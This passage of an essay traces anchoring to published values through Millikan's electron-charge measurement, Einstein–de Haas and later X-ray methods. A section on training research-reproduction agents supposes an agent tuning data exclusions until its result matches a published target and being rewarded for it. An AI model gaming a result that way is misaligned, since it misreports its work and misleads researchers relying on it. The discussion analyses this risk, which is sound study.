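# Anchoring to published values, from the electron charge to AI agents that reproduce research

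## Millikan's number and the reward for matching a published result

Anchoring is the pull of a known number on a later estimate that should be independent of it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) credits the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman and counts it among the most robust findings about human judgment. The standard story of anchoring in physics concerns the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan of the University of Chicago published a precise value in 1913 that was about 0.6% too low. In 1974 Richard Feynman told graduating students at Caltech that later physicists had moved slowly towards the right value because they distrusted results that disagreed with Millikan's.

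Developers now test AI agents on published research and have begun to train them on it. An agent receives a paper, repeats the experiment and earns a score for getting the same result. The worry is that the agent will adjust its work until its result matches the published number, as the physicists in Feynman's story did, even when that number is wrong.

### The oil-drop experiment

Millikan and his student Harvey Fletcher sprayed a mist of clock oil above two horizontal metal plates 16 millimetres apart. (Earlier attempts used water, which evaporated too fast. Perry (2007) compared the two men's memoirs in *Remembering the oil-drop experiment* and found that each remembered suggesting oil.) Now and then a drop fell through a pinhole into the gap, where X-rays had ionised the air, and picked up an electric charge. An observer with a telescope timed the drop as it fell a fixed distance under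 gravity, then put several thousand volts across the plates and timed the same drop as it climbed back.

Those two timings give the charge. A drop this small almost immediately reaches a steady speed, at which the drag of the air balances its weight. Stokes' law puts the drag on a small sphere at 6πηav, where a is the radius, v the speed and η the viscosity of the air, meaning its resistance to flow. For a drop falling at speed v₁, with Δρ the density of the oil minus that of the air and g the acceleration of gravity, the balance is

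(4/3)πa³Δρg = 6πηav₁, so a = √(9ηv₁ / 2gΔρ).

The speed of fall therefore gives the size of a drop far too small to measure directly. When the drop climbs at speed v₂, the electric force has to overcome both weight and drag. With a field of strength E the charge q is

q = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂) / E.

In one passage, Millikan's drop number 6 took 80.708 seconds to climb. The University of Oxford's *Millikan oil drop experiment* calculates its charge as 2.943 × 10⁻¹⁸ coulombs, or that of 18 electrons. Between passages, a drop's charge would jump as it caught another ion from the air, always by a multiple of one basic amount, the charge of the electron, e.

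Millikan first had to correct Stokes' law, which breaks down when a drop is so small that its size approaches the distance an air molecule travels between collisions. Without a correction, small drops seemed to carry a larger unit of charge than big ones. He added a correction term and fitted it to his own drop measurements, so this part of the calculation did not depend on anyone's theory.

The viscosity of air, however, had to come from separate experiments. It enters the charge twice, once in the drag on the climbing drop and once under the square root in the radius, so q varies as η to the power 3/2. Millikan (1913), in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, explained that an error of 0.5% in the viscosity becomes an error of 0.75% in e. He therefore gathered the best determination by each of five different methods. Two were new, begun in his laboratory by Lachlan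 Gilchrist and I. M. Rapp, who did their final calculations at different universities without knowing each other's results. All five lay within one part in a thousand of their mean, and Millikan concluded that the viscosity was known to better than 0.1%.

Millikan's value for the viscosity of air was too low, even though five methods of measuring it had agreed closely with each other. Later measurements came out about 0.5% higher, according to the textbook chapter *Millikans Oil Drop Experiment*. Because e varies as the 3/2 power of the viscosity, a shortfall of little more than 0.4% is enough to explain the whole error in e.

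### What the error bar covered

Statistical error comes from the scatter between repeated readings. If single readings scatter by an amount s, the mean of n independent readings is uncertain by about s/√n, so taking more readings reduces the error. Systematic error shifts every reading the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. If an observer uses the wrong value for the viscosity of air, timing ten thousand more drops will only narrow the statistical uncertainty around the wrong charge.

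The scatter among Millikan's drops implied an uncertainty in e of about one part in 3,000, but he warned that it would be a mistake to believe the charge was known that well. The viscosity, the distance between the plates, the voltage and the scale in the telescope entered every drop's result in the same way. He allowed an uncertainty of 0.1% in each, combined the four as the square root of the sum of their squares, and got 0.2%. His published value was 4.774 ± 0.009 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the electrostatic units of the time, about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

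The modern value is 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Robinson and Zyla (2026) list it as exact in *Physical Constants* because the international system of units now fixes it by definition. Most other entries in their table give an uncertainty of one standard deviation, written σ, in parentheses after the last digits. For example, the mass of the W boson is listed as 80.3625(77), which means 80.3625 with a σ of 0.0077. If the errors follow a bell curve and the physicists have judged them correctly, the true value lies within one σ of the measured one about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Millikan meant his ± as an estimated limit on the error, which is a more generous margin than one σ, but the true charge differed from his value by about three times that limit.

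Laboratories can share a systematic error when they use the same method or take the same input value from the literature. Millikan gave a good example in a footnote. Several German experimenters had agreed on a viscosity about 1.3% above his (the improved value lies between the two). He attributed their agreement partly to several of them having used the same glass tube. Anyone who later measured e with oil drops and used Millikan's viscosity would have gotten a value of e close to his for a similar reason, even without any psychological bias.

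Millikan's selection of drops is also disputed. He wrote that his 58 drops were all the ones he had experimented on over 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left others out. In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng accepts that many of the omitted runs had failed for technical reasons but argues that Millikan left out a few because their charges were too far from what he expected, which appears to Jeng to cross into fraud. David Goodstein of Caltech studied the same notes and disagrees. According to *Landmarks—Millikan Measures the Electron's Charge*, in the magazine Physics, Goodstein holds that Millikan excluded drops because the observations were incomplete. Under either reading, the viscosity is enough to explain the 0.6%.

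### Feynman's claim

In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) accepted that a wrong viscosity had caused Millikan's error and focused on how long the error lasted. He told the students that if they plotted the later measurements against time, they would see each one come out a little higher than the one before, until the values settled at the modern figure. He asked why nobody had found the higher number straight away. His answer was that physicists who got a value well above Millikan's assumed they had made a mistake and searched until they found a reason for it, but "didn't look so hard" when their value was close to his.

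This habit is unequal scrutiny, which means searching hard for errors when a result disagrees with expectation and little when it agrees. It doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose an apparatus has two undiscovered faults, one that raises the result by 0.5% and one that lowers it by the same amount. The faults cancel, and the first result is correct, 0.6% above Millikan's. The difference looks suspicious, so the physicist looks for errors, finds the fault that raises the value and removes it. The result drops to 0.1% above Millikan's, and the physicist stops looking. The correction was genuine, but it made the result less accurate because the other fault is still there.

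A simple formula shows how anchoring could produce the slow creep that Feynman described. Let m be the value an experimenter would have reported without knowing earlier results, a the accepted value, and w the strength of the pull toward a, from 0 for none to 1 for copying. The reported value is then m + w(a − m). If every experimenter would have found the correct charge alone, w is one half, and each new result becomes the accepted value for the next experimenter, an initial error of 0.6% falls to 0.3%, 0.15%, and then about 0.08%. The measurements that SciPython lists in *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) do not rise in steps nearly as regular as these. Feynman gave no data or references in the address, so his account has to be judged by those measurements.

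People who retell the story often change the motive. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures* (2007), a paper about the distance to a neighbouring galaxy, attributes the small shifts to a reluctance to contradict a Nobel prize winner. In that passage, Feynman blamed the way people checked their work and did not mention the prize. The difference matters when the story is applied to machines, because a program has no career to protect but can easily end up checking some answers harder than others. Feynman also told the students that physicists had learned those tricks and that "now we don't have that kind of a disease".

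Physicists call the pattern he described a bandwagon effect, in which measurements from one period agree with each other more than with the true value. Jeng takes the term from Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, and quotes a warning printed in 1980 by the Particle Data Group, which compiles the field's reference tables. The group repeated an old joke about the experimenter who keeps working on the systematic errors until the answer is "right", meaning it agrees with previous experiments, and then publishes. A bandwagon effect is visible in a plot, and its possible causes include anchoring and shared error.

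### Rewarding an agent for agreement

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and act on the output. In a reproduction task, the agent gets a paper and any code and data its authors released. It installs the software, runs the experiment and reports a number. A grader then compares that number with the published one, called the target. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 100 machine-learning papers. One of these papers, on adapting image-and-text models, has a target accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite images. The agent succeeds if it runs the experiment itself and gets a result within a set tolerance of that figure.

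RECLAIM only measures agents. When developers use such a score for training, it becomes a reproduction reward. The model makes many attempts, and training shifts it towards whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The simplest reward is 1 if the agent's number is within the tolerance and 0 otherwise; a graded version gives a higher reward for a smaller gap. Rewards can also include other criteria. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures that they had removed from its copy of each paper. Resemblance to the original figure was only one of five things their automated judge scored, because they hold that a matching plot alone is not a successful replication.

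Builders of training tasks have several reasons to like published results. A task needs a problem and a way to mark the answer, and *Scientist World* (2026) describes a research paper as "almost" a ready-made environment in that sense. Building research tasks by hand takes a lot of expert labour. Falck and colleagues generated 310 tasks automatically from 100 papers, though they still inspected each task by hand. Each year's conferences also provide new papers, which is useful because older ones may already be in a model's training data. *ReplicationBench* (2025) argues for testing agents on established results in astrophysics because the work is realistic without being open-ended.

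All of this assumes that the experiment described in the paper really produces the target number. Millikan's did, but the number was still wrong. An agent that repeated his calculation with his data and his value for the viscosity of air would get 1.592, match the target and deserve its score, because it had reproduced the paper faithfully. An agent told to measure the charge as well as it could would get 1.602 and score zero against the same target with a tolerance of 0.2%.

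The trouble is worse when the published number came from a slip in the code, a lucky run or a choice that the authors never wrote down. A faithful attempt then misses the number, and the agent can reach it only by tuning, which means changing something because the result does not match yet. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at such a paper under the simple reward, as many as Faraday made at each of its training tasks. Seven follow the paper and score 0, while the eighth tries different data exclusions until the number comes out and scores 1. Faraday's training method compares attempts at the same task, so it would push the model away from the seven and towards the eighth.

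Nobody has a good figure for how many targets are wrong. In a public challenge, people used coding agents to check papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 23% of the 2,226 papers examined had at least one falsified or contested claim. Some of those falsifications later turned out to be mistaken, so 23% is not an error rate. Salunkhe and colleagues had 76 runs out of 400 in which the agent carried out a faithful experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Without human reproductions to compare against, they could not separate the agents' errors from errors in the papers.

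### The two disputes

People disagree about whether the physics record shows anchoring. Measurements published close together in time tend to agree better than those published far apart. *Not Normal* (2016) found this in particle physics, in nuclear physics and for the fundamental constants, but not in medicine, and attributes it to either expectations or common methods. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) leaves the same two explanations open, an over-eagerness to replicate earlier work and shared sources of systematic error. For the electron charge, an obvious candidate for the shared error is the viscosity of air, which Feynman himself named.

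The other dispute is whether this history predicts what a rewarded agent will do. The physicists Feynman described knew the published value and could choose when to stop checking, and so can an agent that has read the paper. But the agent is rewarded directly for agreement, which the physicists were not, and it can try fifty versions of an analysis in the time a laboratory needed for one. These differences suggest a stronger pull toward the published value than anything in the history of e. On the other hand, the agent's developers can hide the target, read every command it ran, and withhold the reward for a match it reached the wrong way, none of which was possible with a physicist in 1925.

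## The view that published values pull later measurements

People who think Feynman was right hold that a published value affects which results physicists check again, and that this alone can move honest measurements towards it. They do not accuse later physicists of copying Millikan. The evidence comes mostly from episodes in the history of physics. Jeng surveyed a range of them, Allan Franklin wrote about the bandwagon effect, and the historian Peter Galison reconstructed one episode from the experimenters' papers and letters.

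### How honest corrections produce a biased result

Scrutiny is unequal when an experimenter keeps looking for faults while the result disagrees with the expected value, then publishes once the two agree. The search has to stop somewhere, because a delicate apparatus always has some small fault left. Galison (1982), in *Theoretical Predispositions in Experimental Physics*, calls the point where the search ends the "stopping place" and remarks that it is often the predicted result.

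This can move the average across many laboratories. Suppose that every apparatus for measuring the electron charge has two hidden faults, each equally likely to raise the result by 0.5% or lower it by 0.5%. If nobody looked for faults, a quarter of the laboratories would report a value 1.6% above Millikan's, half would report the correct value, which is 0.6% above his, and a quarter would report a value 0.4% below his. The average of all the results would be correct.

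Now suppose that each laboratory looks for faults only while its result is more than 0.2% away from Millikan's, and removes each fault as it finds it. A laboratory that starts 1.6% above Millikan's value removes both faults, finds nothing more and publishes the correct value, which is 0.6% above. One that starts 0.4% below removes one fault, reaches 0.1% above and stops. Of the laboratories that start at the correct value, half first find the fault that raises the result, drop to 0.1% above and stop. The other half first find the fault that lowers it, rise to 1.1% above, keep looking and return to 0.6%.

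In the end half the laboratories report 0.6% and half report 0.1%, so the average is 0.35%. Nobody cheated, and every correction removed a real fault. The results agree with each other better than they did before anyone checked, but their average has moved about two fifths of the way to Millikan's value. If no laboratory had checked its result, the average would have been right, and if all of them had, every result would have been right.

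Physicists can't avoid this pull by having no expectations. Galison gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who built an apparatus in 1861 to find out whether an electric current carries momentum. Maxwell couldn't predict how large the effect should be, and when he saw none, he later treated his failures as evidence that it didn't exist. A calculation in 1915 put the tilt he was looking for at about 0.00013 radians, far too small for him to see. Without a predicted value, an experimenter may miss a real effect or fail to tell it from a disturbance. Disagreement with a good prediction also often means that something is broken.

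### Einstein, de Haas and Barnett

In 1915 Albert Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas tested André-Marie Ampère's old idea that magnets owe their magnetism to tiny currents inside them, which they took to be orbiting electrons. An electron of mass m and charge e that sweeps out an area A each second has an angular momentum of 2mA and acts as a small magnet of strength eA, so the ratio of the two is 2m/e, whatever the size or speed of the orbit. Physicists express a measured ratio as the gyromagnetic factor g, which is 2m/e divided by the measured ratio. Orbiting electrons should give g = 1, but the magnetism of iron comes mainly from the electron's spin, which physicists had not yet discovered, and its g is close to 2.

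Einstein and de Haas hung an iron cylinder from a fibre inside a coil. Reversing the coil's magnetic field reverses the iron's magnetisation, and with it the angular momentum of the electrons, so the cylinder twists in the opposite direction to compensate. The twist is tiny, so they built it up by reversing the field in time with the cylinder's natural swing. They measured the motion using a small mirror on the cylinder, which reflected a spot of light onto a scale 145 centimetres away. They reported g = 1.02, with an uncertainty of about 0.10.

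Einstein and de Haas's experiment left plenty of room for error. The earth's magnetic field could twist the cylinder at the same frequency as the effect they wanted to measure, and several orders of magnitude more strongly. They calculated the field of their coil instead of measuring it and estimated the magnetisation of the rod. They left out three readings because the swings were too small to measure accurately, and Galison calculates that including them would have raised g by about 5%. An earlier run had given about 1.4. De Haas told a conference in 1921 that they blamed experimental error for that value because the second had come so close to the theoretical one.

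Few physicists have described unequal scrutiny in their own work so plainly. But the two men also rejected the first run because the iron had not reversed its magnetisation quickly enough for their formula to apply. According to Jeng, Galison guessed in a later book that they corrected the systematic errors that raised g but not some of those that lowered it.

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had proposed a different explanation for such cases in 1961. On his account, the readings scatter widely enough to fit several theories, and the experimenter picks the one they already believe. Galison answers that this can't have happened here, because the reported uncertainty of 10% was far too small to include g = 2. Systematic errors had shifted the result without increasing the scatter in the readings.

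Samuel Barnett of Ohio State University ran the experiment in reverse, spinning an iron rod and measuring the magnetic field this produced. His result in 1915 corresponded to g = 2.3. Jeng also lists a value of 2.0, but Galison found that Barnett derived it only in 1917, from older readings he had thought less reliable. After Einstein and de Haas published, Barnett repeated the work with a more sensitive instrument and got values between 1.1 and 1.4. He wrote that "importance cannot in my opinion be attached to the discrepancies" and took his results as confirmation that g was 1.

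Einstein and de Haas didn't mention the disagreement either. According to *Ampère's Molecular Currents*, an editorial note to Einstein's papers, they acknowledged Barnett's work in the autumn of 1915 and wrote that the two experiments complemented each other very well, even though his g was twice theirs.

Galison's history gives the following sequence of results.

| Published | Experimenter | g |
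|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Barnett | 2.3 |
| 1915 | Einstein and de Haas | 1.02 ± 0.10 |
| 1916 | De Haas | 1.2 |
| 1917 | Barnett | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 1918 | Stewart | about 2.0 |
| 1919 | Beck | 1.88 |
| 1920 | Arvidsson | 2.12 |
| 1923 (measured in 1921) | De Haas | 1.54, then 1.08 |
| 1925 | Barnett and Barnett | 1.89 ± 0.04 |

Barnett's change in 1917 is the best evidence in the table for anchoring. Better methods should bring results closer to the truth, but his went from roughly right to badly wrong, in the direction of a famous published value. He later found faults in the 1917 work, including stray electric currents that the rotation set up in the metal. Those faults explain why his readings were low, and expectation explains why he was content with them. When he and his wife returned to the problem, they took 159 sets of observations and wrote a long discussion of possible errors, down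 to the effect of air currents on the bedplate.

The three results from 1918 to 1920 are evidence against a strong pull. John Quincy Stewart at Princeton, Emil Beck in Zurich and Gustaf Arvidsson in Uppsala all worked after Einstein and de Haas had published, and Beck and Arvidsson expected to confirm them. Beck's value led him to check every cause of error he could think of, especially where he had departed from the original procedure. That is unequal scrutiny, but when he found no fault he published 1.88. The published values rose from about 1 to about 2 within three years, without the gradual change Feynman described.

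### Calculations that came out right

Errors can go unnoticed in the arithmetic as well as in the apparatus. Maxwell's theory predicts that light exerts a pressure equal to the energy per unit volume of the beam. Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull of Dartmouth College tested this between 1900 and 1903 and reported agreement to within about 1%. Thirty years later M. Bell and S. E. Green rechecked the calculation and found that Nichols and Hull had used a wrong value for the conversion between heat and mechanical energy, used some base-ten logarithms in place of natural ones, and made mistakes in several unit conversions. With the arithmetic corrected, the same measurements differed from the theory by about 10%. Lukishova, Masalov and Zadkov (2019), in *A lesson from the history of scientific discovery of measuring the pressure*, add that Hull accepted the error in a 1934 paper with Bell and Green.

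Lukishova and colleagues also doubt that a 1% test was possible. To compare the pressure with the theory, an experimenter has to know the absolute power of the light beam, and even today only the best meters are rated accurate to 1%. They think Nichols and Hull had shown that their readings were repeatable to within 1%, which is much weaker than showing that they were accurate to 1%. (Their letter argues that Pyotr Lebedev of Moscow, who claimed an accuracy of only 20%, deserves the credit for measuring the pressure of light first.) Jeng thinks it is reasonable to suppose that Nichols and Hull published because the agreement looked so good, and that they would have rechecked their calculations if the same mistakes had pushed the result the other way. This is a guess, but it would explain how such elementary mistakes got into print.

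Isaac Newton's calculation of the speed of sound is a more deliberate case. He assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it, which gives a speed of √(p/ρ), where p is the pressure and ρ the density. Compression heats the air, so the correct formula is √(γp/ρ), with γ about 1.4. Newton's formula therefore gives a speed 15% too low, about 290 metres per second instead of 343 at room temperature. But his published figure agreed with the experiments of his day to within 0.1%. He had added corrections for the space that air particles take up and for water vapour, and Jeng points out that Newton could not have known the size of either.

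Newton's corrections had no sound basis. He knew the answer he needed and had enough freedom to reach it, so this was tuning, which goes beyond unequal scrutiny. Other scientists recognized that the corrections were unjustified, and the gap between theory and experiment remained an open problem for more than a century.

A similar case comes from Millikan's own work in the 1920s. He believed that heavy elements formed between the stars and that cosmic rays were the "birth cry" of the new atoms. He and G. Harvey Cameron measured how the rays weakened with depth and fitted the readings by eye with a sum of three exponential curves. Each curve has a height and a rate of decay, so they had six numbers to adjust. They found precise agreement with the theory for helium, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, although both the theory and the absorption formula they used to test it were false.

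### Where the expected number comes from

An expected value can come from a theory, from the experimenter's own earlier work, or from another laboratory's publication. Feynman's story is about the last of these, since no theory told physicists what the charge of the electron should be and only Millikan's number could have pulled them. Most of the vivid cases concern theory. Nichols and Hull expected a value from Maxwell's equations, Millikan and Cameron from Millikan's account of the elements, and Einstein and de Haas from the model of the orbiting electron. In Newton's case, a measured speed influenced a calculation. These examples show that expectation can distort a result, but they are little evidence of how strongly one laboratory's published value affects the next laboratory's measurement.

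In 1921, de Haas seems to have been anchored to his own earlier result. Although he knew that three other laboratories had found a g near 2, he still called the question open after his two new sets of measurements gave 1.54 and then 1.08. Theory may have influenced him as much as his earlier work did, since both gave a value of 1.

Barnett comes closest to Feynman's story. Theory and publication are hard to separate in his case too, because both gave the same number, but the timing helps distinguish their effects. The formula he used in 1915 already assumed orbiting electrons and therefore g = 1, yet he still published a result that disagreed with it by more than a factor of two. He became willing to accept 1 only after Einstein and de Haas had reported it. Galison judges that their theory and their experiment both influenced him. Barnett had also changed instruments between the measurements,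 so this is not a clean comparison.

Early drawings of Saturn are a purer example of one observer's report affecting others, because no theory predicted the two giant moons they showed. Galileo thought he saw a large moon on each side of the planet, and astronomers after him drew the same thing. Jeng cites the historian Albert Van Helden, who attributed the bad drawings to the influence of Galileo's report rather than to poor telescopes. But the astronomers were interpreting an image at the limit of what the eye can see, and a physicist with a stopwatch and a voltmeter has less room for that kind of error.

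The Particle Data Group warned about published values in its own *Review of particle properties* (1980), where an appendix on the growth of information graphed how the group's recommended values had changed over the years. As Jeng quotes it, the group saw "a psychological danger in preparing tables of 'right' answers". It suspected that people who average other people's results have the same weakness as experimenters. It also reminded readers that a new result can lie five standard deviations from the average of all earlier ones and still be correct. If the average were right and everyone had judged the errors properly, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million measurements, so a physicist who trusted the table would naturally take the new result for a mistake.

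In *Physics 403*, a set of University of Rochester lecture slides, BenZvi says that the measurements in some of the group's later graphs scatter around the previously reported value instead of the overall average. Franklin saw a bandwagon effect in measurements of a quantity that describes a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, and other writers have seen one in measurements of the speed of light. Such graphs can suggest that published values pull later measurements, but they can't show what any experimenter did when results disagreed, which is why the story of de Haas and Barnett is useful.

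### Cases chosen in hindsight

Someone who looks for examples of biased physics will find some, whether or not bias is common. Jeng's survey covers three centuries and ends with a request for readers to send in more cases of expectation bias. It has no matching collection of cases in which a result disagreed with the expected value, the physicist looked for a fault and found a real one, and the expected value was right. Laboratories must produce such cases all the time, but historians don't write about them.

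Knowing the right answer also changes how old decisions look. Einstein and de Haas left out three small swings and got the wrong g. Stewart left out his thicker iron wires because he thought magnetic effects at their ends distorted the result, and he got the right g. Both omissions had technical reasons, but only Einstein and de Haas's looks like bias today.

A result can match a wrong value without bias. In the early 1800s, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected Newton's treatment of sound and came within 2.5% of the measured speed. His theory of heat was mistaken and the heat capacity measurements he used were quite inaccurate, but the two errors cancelled. Jeng attributes the match to luck, and a reader who saw only the numbers could not distinguish this case from that of Nichols and Hull.

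A single well-documented case would still be enough to show that competent and honest physicists can settle on a wrong value because they expected it, and de Haas's own account comes close to being one. The listed cases also show that the error can be many times the stated uncertainty and can last for decades. They don't show what proportion of experiments are affected, how large the pull usually is, or whether it happened with the electron charge. Convergence alone wouldn't settle that last question, since scientists have always expected results to converge as methods improve. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that results obtained by different methods would move together "toward a destined centre".

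Estimating how common the bias is requires counting errors regardless of their direction. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal did this in 1978 for mistakes in writing down data. According to Jeng, Rosenthal examined the recording errors in 21 psychology experiments, which included about 140,000 observations by more than 300 people. About two thirds of the errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the roughly half expected from unbiased observers. This proportion doesn't carry over to physics, because the observers were recording people's behaviour and had a hypothesis in mind rather than a published number.

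### Bugs that give the expected answer

Programmers have the same habit when they look for mistakes in code, as a researcher who posts as neq1 describes in *Error detection bias in research*. Suppose an analyst expects a drug to multiply the risk of a disease by about 1.5 and would not be surprised by anything from 0.9 to 2.0. If a bug pushes the estimate to 4, the analyst checks the program line by line and probably finds it. If the true figure is 4 and a bug lowers the estimate to 1.6, the output looks fine and the bug goes unnoticed. Published papers are therefore likely to contain more errors in results that match what the researchers expected.

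A commenter on the post describes how this builds up in a program with many small bugs. When a result is surprising, the programmer fixes the bugs that could explain the surprise but leaves those that push the answer the other way, having decided that they can't be the problem. The commenter adds that most bugs are easy to notice because they produce answers nowhere near the expected one. The danger is greatest with bugs that shift a result slightly, as a wrong viscosity does.

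Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this idea in a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of hindsight. They used a test that the World Bank gave to applicants for research jobs. The applicants first saw six published studies in which teaching adapted to pupils' level had raised test scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. When asked to guess the effect of a similar programme, more than 87% chose a number in that range. They then analysed invented data from two states, in random order. The programme had practically no effect in either state, but the files used the number 99 to mark a missing test score, as the documentation explained. Applicants who overlooked this and treated the 99s as real scores found a benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and a harm of about 0.16 in the other.

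When the bug gave the expected benefit in the first state, 7.8% of the applicants who could run the analysis spotted it. When it gave a surprising harm, 8.8% did, a difference chance could easily produce. In the second state, about 2.0% first noticed the bug when it produced the surprising result, compared with 0.5% when it produced the expected one. Combining both comparisons, Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 18%. If surprise made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 5% of the time. They planned only the first comparison in advance and added the second after seeing that it was more precise, so the evidence is weaker than if they had planned both.

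The effect is in the direction Feynman described, and here published results supplied the expectation. It is modest, since more than nine in ten applicants missed the bug even when their analysis showed the programme harming pupils. In the calculation with two faults, a surprised laboratory always found the next fault if there was one. However, a physicist who disagreed with Millikan could spend months looking for a fault, while an applicant filling in a test had much less reason to. Mistakes are common enough for even a small difference in checking to matter. Ferman and Finamor cite a mass replication that found coding errors in a quarter of recent papers from twelve leading economics and political science journals. Applicants who scored higher on the earlier coding questions found the bug more often, but the estimated effect of surprise was, if anything, larger among them.

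## The view that the drift had ordinary causes

The story about the electron charge depends on a short list of measurements. A physicist can accept every case in Jeng's survey and still doubt Feynman's interpretation of that list. On the rival account, the wrong value lasted because few people measured the charge again and because other physical quantities already contained Millikan's error. A new method then quickly produced the right value.

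### The measurements from 1913 to 1951

The values below come from SciPython's list. The accompanying data file adds the methods and the original figures in electrostatic units (esu).

| Year | Experimenter | Method | e (10⁻¹⁰ esu) | e (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 4.774 | 1.592 ± 0.003 | −0.6% |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 4.774 | 1.592 ± 0.003 | −0.6% |
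| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 4.774 | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | −0.6% |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 4.770 | 1.5911 ± 0.0016 | −0.7% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 4.793 | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | −0.2% |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.806 | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 4.805 | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 | +0.04% |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 4.806 | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 | +0.05% |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 4.8036 | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 | +0.01% |
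| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 4.818 | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 | +0.3% |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 4.752 | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | −1.1% |
| 1937 | Von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 4.796 | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 | −0.15% |
| 1937 | Birge | Review | 4.8029 | 1.6021 ± 0.0002 | −0.005% |
| 1939 | Dunnington | Review | 4.8025 | 1.6019 ± 0.0001 | −0.01% |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | Review | 4.8022 | 1.60185 ± 0.00002 | −0.02% |

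The list contains no new measurement between 1917 and 1928. It covers only the papers its compiler could obtain, but the historian of physics Gerald Holton similarly told the APS magazine Physics that no other experiment improved on Millikan's 1913 result for a decade. The value therefore stayed the same during those years instead of creeping upward.

Almost all of the correction then came in three years. Wadlund's value in 1928 equalled Millikan's, Bäcklin's in 1929 was 0.4% higher, and Bearden's in 1931 was already slightly above the modern one. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that quotes Feynman, names only these three as follow-ups to Millikan's work, and in that order they do rise as he described. But they are weak evidence that the value crept up gradually, because only Bäcklin's lies clearly between the old value and the modern one, and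 its stated uncertainty is wide enough to include the modern one.

The X-ray results of 1935 were all slightly above the modern value, and the later reviews gave lower values, so the X-ray results after 1931 did not approach the modern value from below. The two oil-drop values of 1936 differ by 1.4%, with one above every X-ray result and the other well below Millikan's. Bäcklin had published 1.6028 from X-rays only a year before he and Flemberg published 1.5850 from oil drops. Someone who kept correcting an experiment until it agreed with a known value, whether Millikan's or his own, would hardly have published the oil-drop result.

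### How a crystal gives the charge

The X-ray method finds the electron charge, e, by dividing a large charge by the number of electrons in it. A mole of any substance contains N atoms or molecules, where N is the Avogadro constant. The Faraday constant, F, is the charge that deposits one mole of silver from a solution. Physicists measure it by running a known current for a known time and weighing the silver deposited. Each silver ion takes up one electron, so F = Ne and e = F/N. NIST, the US standards institute, explains this in an article reprinted from the 1974 Encyclopaedia Britannica.

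To find N, physicists counted the atoms in a crystal. Rock salt is a cubic grid of sodium and chlorine ions a distance d apart. Each ion takes up a volume d³, and a mole of salt has 2N ions, so its volume is 2Nd³. The volume is also M/ρ, the mass of a mole divided by the density. Therefore

N = M / 2ρd³, and e = 2Fρd³ / M.

e comes to 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs with present-day figures for rock salt (F = 96,485 coulombs, ρ = 2.164 grams per cubic centimetre, d = 2.820 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres, M = 58.44 grams).

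The difficult quantity is d, the spacing between the crystal's planes of atoms. A crystal reflects X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ for which nλ = 2d sin θ, where n is a whole number. A physicist can use this rule, Bragg's law, to calculate the spacing from the wavelength or the wavelength from the spacing, but must already know one of them.

Earlier, physicists calculated the spacing of a crystal from its density and a value of Avogadro's number, N. Millikan had calculated N from his charge, and a charge 0.6% too low makes N 0.6% too high. The spacing of rock salt then comes out as 2.814 Å instead of 2.820 Å, and every wavelength measured with the crystal is 0.2% too short. Anyone who put that spacing back into the formula for e would have recovered Millikan's value exactly. A shared error like this can spread through a whole field without any psychological cause.

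A ruled grating breaks the circle. It is a mirror with fine parallel grooves at a spacing a, which a physicist can check against an ordinary standard of length. The grooves are thousands of times further apart than the wavelength of the X-rays, so the beam has to graze the surface. If it arrives at a small angle α to the surface, a bright line leaves at a steeper angle β, where

nλ = a(cos α − cos β).

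The wavelength gives d for the crystal, d gives N, and N gives e. Neither the viscosity of air nor Millikan's charge enters the calculation. The method's weakness is that e varies as the cube of the wavelength, so an error of 0.2% in the wavelength becomes 0.6% in e.

### How physicists found the error in the viscosity

Millikan (1910) had already written that the accuracy of his method was limited only by how accurately the viscosity of air was known. In fairness to Feynman, physicists had twenty years to look for Millikan's error in that value.

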